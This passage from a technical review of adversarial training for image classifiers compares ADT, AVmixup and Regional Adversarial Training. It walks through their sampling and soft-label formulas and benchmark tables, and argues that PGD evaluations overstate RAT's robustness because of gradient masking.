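5. Draw perturbations from the finished distribution and update the network's weights to lower their loss, with the original one-hot labels.

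Steps 2 to 4 need 35 gradient computations per image, against seven for PGD training, so ADT is nearly five times slower. Two faster versions train a second network, a generator, to produce the distribution for any image. One outputs μ and σ, and the other turns random noise directly into perturbations. Both are nearly twice as fast as PGD training.

The main version varies each pixel value independently, so it cannot represent two separate groups of perturbations without also covering mixtures of them. It is therefore better suited to exploring the area around one maximum than to covering several distant ones, although distant maxima are a large part of the case for training on a region. The noise-based generator does not have this restriction, but it did not produce a more robust classifier.

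### What ADT gained on CIFAR-10

Dong and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each method at ε = 8/255, stopping one epoch after the learning rate dropped. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all six attacks.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | Worst case over six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
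| ADT, main version | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| ADT, generator for μ and σ | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
| ADT, generator from noise | 88.00% | 52.28% | 49.81% |

The main version raised worst-case accuracy by 2.3 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Worst-case gains were similar on CIFAR-100 (24.49% to 27.13%) and on SVHN at ε = 4/255 (73.38% to 75.55%). Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains, because ADT also did better against SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest SPSA setting rose from 54.37% to 56.27%.

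These results give little support to the idea that ADT helps by preparing the network for unseen attacks. Accuracy was lower under the worst of six attacks than under 20-step PGD by 1.8 points for the PGD-trained network, 1.6 for the main ADT network, and 1.9 and 2.5 for the two ADT versions with generators. ADT made the network somewhat more robust in general but left the differences between attacks about the same, which fits the regularisation argument better. Dong and colleagues also found that the loss around test images was flatter after ADT.

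The most direct evidence that variety matters comes from changing the entropy weight, λ. Dong and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, using the generator for μ and σ. Robust accuracy and the entropy of the distributions generally rose with λ, but accuracy fell when λ was too large. The main results use λ = 0.01.

ADT's advantage shrank against a stronger baseline. Dong and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 networks with both PGD and ADT, using the early stopping and weight decay from a well-tuned PGD recipe. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 54.52% with PGD training and 55.43% with the main version of ADT, a gain of 0.9 points instead of 2.2. The generator versions gained only 0.4 and 0.6 points. Dong and colleagues tested these networks only against PGD, so it is unclear how much of the worst-case gain would remain.

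Because ADT keeps one-hot labels, its gains cannot come from softer labels, as they might with AVmixup or RAT. However, the main version uses five times as much computation for the attack, so a fairer baseline would give PGD the same amount. This objection does not apply to the generator versions, but their gains over the tuned baseline are small. All the reported accuracies are for test images, so they do not show whether ADT narrows the robust generalisation gap.

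Song and colleagues object that learning a distribution for every image is slow, and that ADT gives the same label to perturbations near the clean image and far from it. RAT instead draws its samples from the path of a single PGD run, which adds almost no computation to the attack.

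## How does Regional Adversarial Training choose and label its training points?

RAT runs PGD once on each image and draws its training points from the triangle formed by the clean image and two points on the attack's path. Labels get softer the further a point lies from the clean image. AVmixup, published a year earlier, does much the same with a line instead of a triangle.

### AVmixup: points along a line

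Lee, Lee and Yoon adapted mixup to blend each image with a point in its own adversarial direction instead of with a second image. PGD first finds a perturbation δ of the clean image x. AVmixup multiplies δ by a factor γ of at least 1, which gives a point called the adversarial vertex:

$$x_{av}=x+\gamma\delta$$

The training point is a random blend of the clean image and the vertex, and its label is the same blend of two smoothed labels:

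$$\hat x=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x_{av},\qquad \hat y=\alpha\,\phi(y,\lambda_1)+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(y,\lambda_2),\qquad \alpha\sim U(0,1)$$

Here φ(y, λ) is a smoothed label that gives the true class probability λ. On CIFAR-10, Lee, Lee and Yoon set γ = 2, λ₁ = 1.0 and λ₂ = 0.1. The clean image therefore keeps its one-hot label, while the label at the vertex gives the true class 10%. Halfway between them, at α = 0.5, the training point is PGD's adversarial example, and its label gives the true class 55% and each of the nine others 5%.

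Regional Adversarial Training extends the line beyond PGD's result because PGD takes many small steps and may finish inside the ε-ball instead of on its surface. With feature scattering, which builds its adversarial examples in one step and ends on the surface, it uses γ = 1 on CIFAR-10.

Changing γ also changes the labels inside the ball. If γ = 1 and the other settings stay the same, PGD's adversarial example becomes the vertex and its label gives every class 10%, so training no longer favours the right answer there. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 7.4% with γ = 1 and 53.2% with γ = 2. Lee, Lee and Yoon acknowledge that finding suitable values takes a search.

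The training points also have limited variety. Adachi, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Masking and Mixing Adversarial Training*, point out that AVmixup scales the perturbation by the same factor across the whole image. Song and colleagues similarly object that AVmixup does not account for the variety of adversarial directions around an image.

### From the attack path to a training point

RAT gets its extra directions from a single PGD run. For each image in a batch, the procedure is:

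1. Start PGD at a random point in the ε-ball and run it for K steps, keeping the perturbed image after every step.
2. Find the first of these images that the network misclassifies, the first adversarial point x_f. The image after the last step is the end adversarial point x_e.
3. Pick a random point x̄ on the segment between x_f and x_e. The direction from x to x̄ is the direction of the sample.
4. Pick a random scale factor s between 0 and a maximum S, and move s times as far as x̄ in that direction. This gives the training point x̂.
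5. Compute the true class's share of the label, β, from s, and divide the rest equally among the other classes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the image has m training points.

In symbols, the sampler is

$$\bar x=\lambda x_f+(1-\lambda)x_e,\quad \lambda\sim U(0,1)\qquad\qquad \hat x=x+s(\bar x-x)$$

and the true class's share of the label is

$$\beta=\beta_{max}-s\,\frac{\beta_{max}-\beta_{min}}{S}$$

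The trainer then minimises the average cross-entropy over all n images and all m samples of each:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}L\big(f_\theta(\hat x_i^{\,j}),\hat y_i^{\,j}\big)$$

This objective contains no maximisation. PGD still searches for a high loss, but only to set the corners of the triangle.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already used the first misclassified point in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They stopped PGD as soon as the network made a mistake, or a few steps later, and trained on that point alone. They were concerned that a full PGD run could carry images deep into another class's region, where the network has trouble fitting both classes.

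The earlier *CAT* (2020) also softens labels with distance. Cheng, Lei and colleagues give each training image its own ε, which grows as long as the attack fails, and smooth the label in proportion to that ε. They argue that in a two-class problem, a good classifier should give 50% to each class for an image perturbed exactly to the decision boundary, so a one-hot label is the wrong target there.

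### The published settings

The 2021 paper, which Song and colleagues followed with a journal version in 2024, uses nearly the same settings as AVmixup:

| Setting | AVmixup | RAT |
|---|---|---|
| Network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-10 |
| Training attack, with ε = 8/255 | PGD, ten steps of 2/255 | PGD, ten steps of 2/255 |
| Largest scale factor | γ = 2 | S = 2 |
| Possible scale factors | Any value from 0 to 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 2.0 |
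| True class's share of the label, from clean image to farthest point | 100% to 10% | 100% to 10% |
| Training points per image | 1 | 2 |
| Training steps | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Steps at which the learning rate drops | 40,000 and 60,000 | 30,000 and 45,000 |

Song and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10 are about 205 epochs. They also trained a PreActResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with S = 3.

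RAT takes slightly longer than standard adversarial training because every update uses two perturbed images instead of one. Finding x_f adds very little time, since PGD runs the network on each intermediate image anyway. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 training steps took 47.95 minutes with RAT, 14% longer than the 41.88 minutes with standard adversarial training.

### A worked example

Consider an image with only two pixel values, measured in brightness levels of 1/255, with the clean image at (0, 0). Suppose that PGD first fools the network at x_f = (4, −4) and ends at x_e = (8, 8). With λ = 0.25, the direction point is

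$$\bar x=0.25\,(4,-4)+0.75\,(8,8)=(7,5)$$

With s = 1.5, the training point is 1.5 × (7, 5) = (10.5, 7.5). The true class's share is β = 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.9/2 = 0.325, which leaves 0.675, or 0.075 for each of the nine other classes. Other scale factors in the same direction give:

| s | Training point | True class | Each other class | Inside the ε-ball? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 100% | 0% | Yes |
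| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 77.5% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 1 | (7, 5) | 55% | 5% | Yes |
| 1.5 | (10.5, 7.5) | 32.5% | 7.5% | No |
| 2 | (14, 10) | 10% | 10% | No |

RAT draws a second sample with its own λ and s. If λ = 0.8 and s = 0.6, the direction point is (4.8, −1.6) and the training point is (2.88, −0.96), whose label assigns 73% to the true class and 3% to each other class. The loss for the image is the average of the two samples' losses.

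Soft labels can reverse the direction of a training update. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to a class's logit is the network's probability for that class minus the probability the label assigns to it. Suppose the network gives the true class 40% at (10.5, 7.5). With a one-hot label, the gradient is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the update raises the true class's logit. With RAT's label, it is 0.4 − 0.325 = 0.075, so the update lowers the logit slightly, even though the network is probably right about the class.

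### Nearly half the samples lie outside the ball

The sample (10.5, 7.5) exceeds the limit of 8 levels. Neither RAT's published formula nor its published algorithm projects samples back into the ε-ball, and AVmixup's algorithm doesn't either.

In the example, samples leave the ball once s exceeds 8/7, or about 1.14. With real images, they leave it at practically any s above 1. If the random start is uniform, a single PGD step of 2 levels pushes about an eighth of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values to the limit. Some of these values will almost certainly be at the same limit after the last step, so they will be at that limit in x̄ too, and any s above 1 takes them past it. Ten of RAT's 21 scale factors on CIFAR-10 are above 1, so about 48% of its samples lie outside the ball. On ImageNette, 20 of the 31 scale factors are above 1, so about 65% of samples lie outside.

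RAT can train on points outside the ball because the threat model limits only the attacker. But the rule that the average loss cannot exceed the maximum loss applies only to perturbations inside the ball, so it does not show that RAT's samples are milder than the worst permitted one. Song and colleagues plotted the loss for one CIFAR-10 image in one direction, and it rose with s. Many of the samples beyond s = 1 are probably harder to classify than PGD's result, although the model is also trained to be less confident on them.

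By the paper's formula, the farthest bound of the expanded region is at s = S, which is 2 or 3, and s = 1 gives a point on the segment between x_f and x_e. Song and colleagues write that a sample with s = 1 lies at the farthest bound, but they probably meant s = S. If the scale factor stopped at 1, no sample would leave the ball, and on CIFAR-10 the true class's share would never fall below 55%.

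Even the expanded region is tiny compared with the ball. The triangle is a two-dimensional slice through a space of 3,072 dimensions, although the slice changes whenever PGD starts from a new random point or the network's weights change. The samples are also denser near the clean image. With S = 2, 11 of the 21 scale factors fall within the original triangle, which covers a quarter of the expanded triangle's area.

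### What the labels reward

At s = 2 on CIFAR-10 and s = 3 on ImageNette, the label gives every class 10%. This label is the same whatever the photograph shows, so it only trains the network to give all classes equal probability. On CIFAR-100, the true class also gets 10% at the farthest point, but each of the 99 others gets only about 0.9%, so the label still favours the true class by a factor of 11.

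The average scale factor on CIFAR-10 is 1, so the average label gives the true class 55%. This is much softer than ordinary label smoothing. Lee, Lee and Yoon compared AVmixup, whose average is also 55%, with PGD training on labels that give the true class 80% and 90%, so their comparisons do not match the amount of smoothing.

Song and colleagues justify the labels with the same plot of one image, reasoning that if the loss rises with distance, the label should become less confident with distance. The plot is weak evidence for this because PGD chose the direction to raise the loss, and the plot describes the network's mistakes rather than what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that humans classify attacked images with about 90% accuracy, which suggests that the labels should be much more confident than the 55% that RAT gives the true class at s = 1.

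The labels also don't depend on which class the attack pushes the image towards. If PGD pushes an image of a dog towards "cat", RAT's label gives "truck" the same probability as "cat". This makes the labels more plausible as a way to reduce overconfidence than as a description of perturbed images.

### The labels are the same as AVmixup's

AVmixup's labels depend on distance, as they do in Regional Adversarial Training. AVmixup uses an existing form of label smoothing for the two ends of its line, then blends those two labels according to the position of the training point. Song and colleagues present their labels as an advance on AVmixup, which they describe as using an existing form of label smoothing, but that description fits only the labels at the two ends.

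The dependence is in fact identical. AVmixup's training point is

$$\hat x=x+(1-\alpha)\gamma\,\delta$$

so its scale factor is s = (1 − α)γ. The true class's share of the label is

$$\alpha\lambda_1+(1-\alpha)\lambda_2=\lambda_1-(1-\alpha)(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)=\lambda_1-s\,\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{\gamma}$$

This is RAT's formula with γ in place of S, λ₁ in place of β_max and λ₂ in place of β_min. On CIFAR-10 both methods set these parameters to 2, 1.0 and 0.1, so AVmixup and RAT give the same label at every scale factor. In the worked example, AVmixup at s = 1.5 would train on (12, 12) instead of (10.5, 7.5) and would also assign 32.5% to the true class.

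"Distance" here means a multiple of the perturbation, not a fixed number of brightness levels. With λ = 1 and s = 1.5, RAT trains on (6, −6), which is inside the ball, and gives the true class 32.5%. The end point (8, 8) is further from the clean image but has s = 1, so its true class gets 55%. A label based on actual distance would give the true class a lower probability at (8, 8) than at (6, −6).

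RAT therefore adds two things to AVmixup: a spread of directions and a second sample per image. (It also uses a list of scale factors instead of a continuous range, but with steps of 0.1 this should hardly matter.)

### How much the directions vary

The spread of directions depends on when PGD first succeeds. For a rough estimate, suppose that PGD starts from a uniformly random point in the ball and that the signs of the gradient stay the same at every step. Seen from the clean image, the angle between x_f and x_e is then:

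| Step at which the attack first succeeds | Angle between x_f and x_e |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67° |
| 2 | 49° |
| 4 | 23° |
| 8 or later | 0° |

The angle is large because, after one step, a perturbation is still mostly the random start. When PGD fools the network quickly on an image, much of the variety RAT adds would therefore be random noise rather than a different way of fooling the network. Real gradients change sign along the path, so later points should vary more than they do in the table.

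A larger problem is that x_f does not exist when PGD never succeeds. Song and colleagues say that most PGD runs pass through at least one or two adversarial points, and they assume that every run does. This assumption is hard to reconcile with their own result that the finished CIFAR-10 network resists ten-step PGD on about 71% of test images. The training attack uses the same number and size of steps, and networks usually resist attacks better on training images than on test images, so late in training most images probably have no first adversarial point.

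When the attack fails, Zhang and colleagues' method trains on the last point of the path. If RAT's code does the same and sets x_f equal to x_e, every sample from an image that survives the attack lies on AVmixup's line. RAT would then be AVmixup with two samples per image for most of the training set, and the triangle would exist only for images that the network misclassifies under attack.

### Standard adversarial training as a special case

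Song and colleagues note that standard adversarial training is a special case of RAT. Setting x_f equal to x_e leaves only one direction, and setting s = 1 puts every sample at PGD's final point. Setting β_max = β_min = 1 makes the label one-hot. All samples of an image are then identical, so averaging over them changes nothing.

The same formulas also cover several other methods:

| Method | Direction | Scale factor s | True class's share of the label | Samples per image |
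|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on clean images | None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Standard adversarial training | Last PGD point | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| PGD training with label smoothing | Last PGD point | 1 | Fixed, for example 90% | 1 |
| AVmixup | Last PGD point | 0 to 2 | 100% to 10% | 1 |
| RAT | Between first and last adversarial points | 0 to 2 | 100% to 10% | 2 |

Comparing RAT with standard adversarial training changes the directions, the scale factors, the labels and the number of samples all at once. Comparing it with AVmixup under the same training schedule changes only the directions and the number of samples. Giving AVmixup two samples per image as well would isolate the effect of the triangle.

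## Are the gains reported for Regional Adversarial Training real?

Song and colleagues report that RAT reached 70.57% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.74% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy also rose, from 86.92% to 93.17%. The true gain in robustness is probably much smaller, because their results show that PGD misses many perturbations that fool the RAT network. The 2021 paper doesn't report AutoAttack results, which would show how many.

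### Accuracy on three datasets

Song and colleagues compared RAT with standard adversarial training, TRADES, AVmixup and the main version of ADT. They attacked the test images with FGSM, and with PGD and CW using the same ten steps of 2/255 as in training. They also ran NAttack, a black-box attack that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. It tries 300 random perturbations per round for up to 200 rounds, shifting the search towards those that work best. This can take 60,000 queries per image, so they ran it on only 1,000 test images.

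| Dataset | Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | CW | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 86.92% | 55.58% | 47.74% | 48.64% | 47.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.84% | 59.23% | 50.39% | 51.02% | 50.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 92.40% | 76.92% | 62.19% | 56.83% | 58.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADT | 87.98% | 58.25% | 49.27% | 50.38% | 47.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | RAT | 93.17% | 77.51% | 70.57% | 65.54% | 69.70% |
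| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 60.03% | 28.27% | 24.34% | 23.95% | 26.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 57.64% | 29.80% | 26.43% | 25.25% | 27.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 69.48% | 52.95% | 29.53% | 24.00% | 30.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | ADT | 62.63% | 29.94% | 24.53% | 25.04% | 27.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | RAT | 70.65% | 57.16% | 37.03% | 27.45% | 40.70% |
| ImageNette | Standard adversarial | 83.52% | 57.76% | 53.58% | 52.92% | 50.90% |
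| ImageNette | TRADES | 82.52% | 58.01% | 53.73% | 53.25% | 52.20% |
| ImageNette | AVmixup | 87.87% | 58.55% | 50.14% | 45.22% | 54.10% |
| ImageNette | ADT | 78.83% | 56.05% | 52.99% | 51.82% | 51.50% |
| ImageNette | RAT | 86.19% | 74.75% | 61.83% | 55.82% | 59.60% |

RAT has the highest accuracy under every attack, and each training step takes only 14% longer. It also has the highest clean accuracy except on ImageNette, where AVmixup does better.

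Song and colleagues also plotted the difference between training and test accuracy, and RAT's was the smallest on all three datasets, both on clean images and under PGD. The difference under PGD is a direct measurement of the robust generalisation gap, but its reliability depends on the attack. If PGD misses successful perturbations on both training and test images, both accuracies are too high, and the difference between them could be larger or smaller than the real gap.

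RAT's reported accuracy is also high enough to raise doubt. In 2021, the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images was 60.07%, from a network with 267 million parameters. RAT's lowest figure on CIFAR-10 is more than five points higher, and it comes from a much smaller network, WRN-34-10.

### A weak baseline

Song and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps after the first drop in the learning rate, but they do not mention early stopping for standard adversarial training. Lee, Lee and Yoon trained their PGD baseline in nearly the same way, and its robust accuracy on held-out images began to fall at about the time the learning rate first dropped.

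Dong and colleagues reached 55.90% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the same architecture with early stopping and a better weight decay. This is 8.2 points above Song and colleagues' baseline and reduces RAT's lead under PGD from 22.8 points to 14.7.

The AVmixup baseline on CIFAR-100 is also weak. Song and colleagues report 29.53% accuracy for it under ten-step PGD, but Lee, Lee and Yoon had published 39.98% for the same architecture, ε and number of steps. RAT's 37.03% is 7.5 points above the first figure but 3 points below the second. AVmixup's published clean accuracy, 74.81%, is also higher than RAT's 70.65%. On CIFAR-10, the two papers' figures for AVmixup under PGD agree to within half a point.

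### Soft labels supply most of the gain

Song and colleagues added RAT's two components to standard adversarial training one at a time on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92% | 47.74% | 48.64% |
| With samples from the triangle, one-hot labels | 87.67% | 52.59% | 50.87% |
| With samples and soft labels (full RAT) | 93.17% | 70.57% | 65.34% |

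Sampling adds 4.85 points of accuracy under PGD and 2.23 under CW. Soft labels add another 17.98 and 14.47 points, or 79% and 87% of the total gain. Almost all of the improvement in clean accuracy also appears when the soft labels are added.

The network trained with sampling alone is 3.3 points below Dong and colleagues' early-stopped PGD network, so its gain might disappear with a better baseline. Softer labels can raise accuracy as much without sampling. When Lee, Lee and Yoon trained on PGD's single worst point with a label that gave the true class 80%, accuracy under ten-step PGD rose 5.8 points, from 47.69% to 53.49%. Their starting accuracy was almost the same as in the sampling experiment.

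The comparison with AVmixup is more favourable to the triangle. AVmixup gives its training points the same labels as RAT at every scale factor, yet RAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8.4 points higher under PGD and 8.7 points higher under CW. Varied directions and a second sample per image therefore seem to help more when the labels are soft. This would be the best evidence for training on a region if the accuracies were reliable.

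Song and colleagues also varied the true class's share of the label at the clean image and at the farthest point:

| True class's share, from clean image to farthest point | Average share | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 10% | 55% | 70.57% | 65.54% |
| 80% to 10% | 45% | 66.44% | 63.47% |
| 100% to 30% | 65% | 64.87% | 61.53% |
| 60% to 10% | 35% | 62.93% | 59.88% |
| 100% to 50% | 75% | 62.86% | 56.95% |

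Accuracy under PGD depends on how steeply the label loses confidence with distance, and hardly at all on how soft the label is on average. The last two settings have very different average labels, but the share falls by 50 points in both, and their PGD accuracies differ by less than 0.1 points. This fits Song and colleagues' idea that labels should change with distance, but it also fits the possibility that the steep change in confidence misdirects PGD.

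The figures in the 2021 paper are not fully consistent. RAT's clean accuracy with the usual label setting (100% to 10%) is 93.17% in the main results but 90.94% in the comparison of label settings, although the PGD and CW accuracies match. The lower figure would reduce the gain in clean accuracy from 6.25 points to 4.02. There is also a trivial difference in RAT's accuracy under CW, which is 65.54% in two tables and 65.34% in the ablation.

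### AVmixup had the same weakness against CW

Lee, Lee and Yoon's own results for AVmixup show large gains under PGD and much smaller ones under CW:

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, one-hot labels | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 80% labels | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
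| CIFAR-100 | PGD, one-hot labels | 61.29% | 25.17% | 22.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, 80% labels | 62.10% | 28.81% | 26.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 74.81% | 38.49% | 23.46% |

On CIFAR-100, AVmixup raises accuracy by 13.3 points under PGD but by only half a point under CW, where ordinary label smoothing does better. AVmixup also raises accuracy under 20-step PGD by 3.7 points on SVHN and by 7.2 on Tiny ImageNet, but there are no CW results for these two datasets.

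Lee, Lee and Yoon acknowledge that AVmixup may not withstand kinds of attack it was not trained on. They suggest that blending points along a line ties the network closely to the particular points it sees in training. To illustrate this, they trained a network with mixup on images with added Gaussian noise, and it classified noisy test images more accurately than clean ones (94.85% against 92.56%).

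They hoped that more diverse training attacks would help, so they combined AVmixup with feature scattering, which perturbs a whole batch of images in one step based on the relations between them and also uses soft labels. The combination reached 82.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD and 71.88% under CW. These accuracies depended heavily on the labels. Raising the true class's share of the label at the adversarial vertex from 50% to 70% increased accuracy under PGD from 71.55% to 82.31%. On CIFAR-100, the network was slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), so the attack was not finding harmful directions.

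### How soft labels can mislead an attack

A network can get a high score under PGD with no adversarial training whatsoever. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a WRN-34-10 on clean CIFAR-10 images with very soft labels, which gave the true class 19% and each other class 9%. They compared it with a network trained against PGD:

| Attack | Soft labels only | PGD training |
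|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| The same 20 steps with the CW loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| A different target class at each of 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes (APGD) | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| 20 restarts from varied logits | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD perturbations made on an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

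The network with soft labels has almost no robustness. Tashiro and colleagues' attack, which starts from varied logits, fools it on nearly every image. Even perturbations computed on a different network fool it over 90% of the time. PGD overestimates its robustness because the network's gradients lead the attack away from perturbations that would fool it.

Fu and colleagues trace part of the effect to the margins between logits. With K classes, if a share α of the label is spread evenly over all of them, the cross-entropy is

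$$L=\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ne y}M_i+\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\ne y}e^{-M_i}\Big)$$

where Mᵢ is the true class's logit minus the logit of class i. The second term is the usual loss and always rewards larger margins. The first term penalises them. The two balance when every margin equals the logarithm of the true class's share divided by another class's share. With shares of 19% and 9%, this is log(19/9), or about 0.75. In the trained network, logits ranged only from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for one-hot labels.

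Small logits alone would not stop PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient, so the gradient's direction must be wrong as well. Fu and colleagues found that larger steps and different starting points made attacks much more effective, which suggests that PGD gets stuck in a poor region near the clean image. They say they have not found the underlying reason.

RAT's labels set a different target margin at each distance. For ten classes and a true-class share of β, the target is log(9β/(1 − β)):

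| Scale factor s | True class's share | Target margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 77.5% | 3.4 |
| 1 | 55% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 |

A network that matched these targets would steadily lose confidence along the directions PGD finds, but still classify correctly everywhere along them inside the ε-ball. Because PGD follows whatever slope raises the cross-entropy, it could end at a point where the network's confidence is low but its prediction is correct, and miss another direction in which the prediction changes. This is a conjecture about RAT, but it would explain why accuracy under PGD is highest when the label's confidence falls most steeply.

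### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, designed AutoAttack because researchers kept breaking defences that had looked strong in their original tests. Common causes were badly tuned attacks and gradient masking, and most papers relied on PGD or something weaker. AutoAttack runs four attacks:

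- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy, with step sizes that adjust automatically.
- APGD-DLR is the same attack with a loss that divides the margin by the spread of the largest logits, so shrinking all the logits makes no difference.
- FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.
- Square Attack uses random search and needs no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't choose settings that make their own defence look stronger. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed dramatically against certain networks, but at least one always worked well. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, also uses AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking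 covered more than 120 networks and also listed the best known estimate of each one's robust accuracy.

Gains under PGD often shrink under AutoAttack even when nothing is badly wrong. In *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*, Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) trained on points between pairs of images, with labels blended from both. Their attack adjusted the perturbations of both images and the mixing ratio to find the worst point between them.

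| CIFAR-10 network and training method | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 49.8% | 47.3% |
| ResNet-18, mix two images and then attack | 51.9% | 47.1% |
| ResNet-18, Bunk and colleagues' method | 54.0% | 48.7% |
| WRN-34, PGD training | 56.54% | 51.99% |
| WRN-34, Bunk and colleagues' method | 58.34% | 52.69% |

(The ResNet-18 rows use 100-step PGD and a cheaper version of AutoAttack. The WRN-34 rows use ten-step PGD and the full version.)

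The simpler mixing method gains 2.1 points under PGD but loses 0.2 under AutoAttack. Bunk and colleagues' method keeps a real but much smaller gain of 1.4 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.7 on the WRN-34. In most cases Square Attack found no successful perturbations that the other three attacks missed, so gradient masking is unlikely.

### The precedent of feature scattering

Feature scattering is a more serious case. Dong and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 when they evaluated ADT:

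| Attack | Feature scattering | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77.40% | 58.30% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 70.85% | 50.03% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 68.81% | 49.40% |
| CW, 30 steps | 58.46% | 50.23% |
| Attack on the network's internal features | 37.45% | 50.46% |
| Worst case over all attacks | 37.40% | 48.26% |

Feature scattering appears 21 points better than PGD training under 20-step PGD, but it is 11 points worse over all attacks. Testing with CW revealed only about a third of the overestimate.

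In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) link this failure to soft labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on examples perturbed with a large random step and a single FGSM step. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% with one-hot labels. With labels that gave the true class a probability of 25%, it was about 75%, higher than for any known defence, though the network was still not robust.

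They then built an attack that takes guidance from a second network whose gradients are not misleading. It pushes the target network's logits towards those that the second network gives the perturbed image, and away from the target's own logits for the clean image. In their tests, every network below had trained with heavily smoothed labels:

| Dataset | Training method | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
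|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature scattering | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature scattering | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-100, AVmixup's accuracy under CW is 27.4%, almost the same as the 27.45% that Song and colleagues report for RAT. The guided attack reduced AVmixup's accuracy to 1.9%.

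This does not show that RAT would collapse in the same way. The labels Naseer and colleagues list for AVmixup match the version combined with feature scattering, which makes its perturbations in one step. RAT is closer to the version based on ten-step PGD. When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks, soft labels caused much less masking, and the PGD rows in the table hardly change under the guided attack. But this result may not carry over to RAT, because those networks always trained on the finished PGD perturbation. RAT uses PGD to find directions and then scales the perturbation at random, so nearly half its training points are weaker than the PGD attack.

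Naseer and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on AVmixup. They did run its four attacks separately on feature scattering:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 64.2% | 44.8% |
| APGD-DLR | 48.9% | 3.0% |
| FAB | 40.8% | 8.3% |
| Square Attack | 59.1% | 24.7% |

APGD-CE, the closest of the four attacks to ordinary PGD, misses most of the problem. So does the gradient-free Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries per image. A good score against a gradient-free attack therefore doesn't prove robustness, because random search can be too inefficient to find adversarial examples that exist.

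### Warning signs in RAT's results

With standard adversarial training, TRADES and ADT, accuracies under PGD and CW differ by no more than 1.2 points on any of Song and colleagues' three datasets. With the two methods whose labels soften with distance, CW is clearly the stronger attack:

| Accuracy under PGD minus accuracy under CW | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
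| TRADES | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| ADT | −1.1 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| AVmixup | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| RAT | 5.0 | 9.6 | 6.0 |

On CIFAR-100, CW therefore fools the RAT network on at least 9.6% of the test images on which PGD fails. Both attacks use the same number of steps, step size and ε-ball, and differ only in their loss. PGD clearly overestimates RAT's robustness, though by how much is uncertain.

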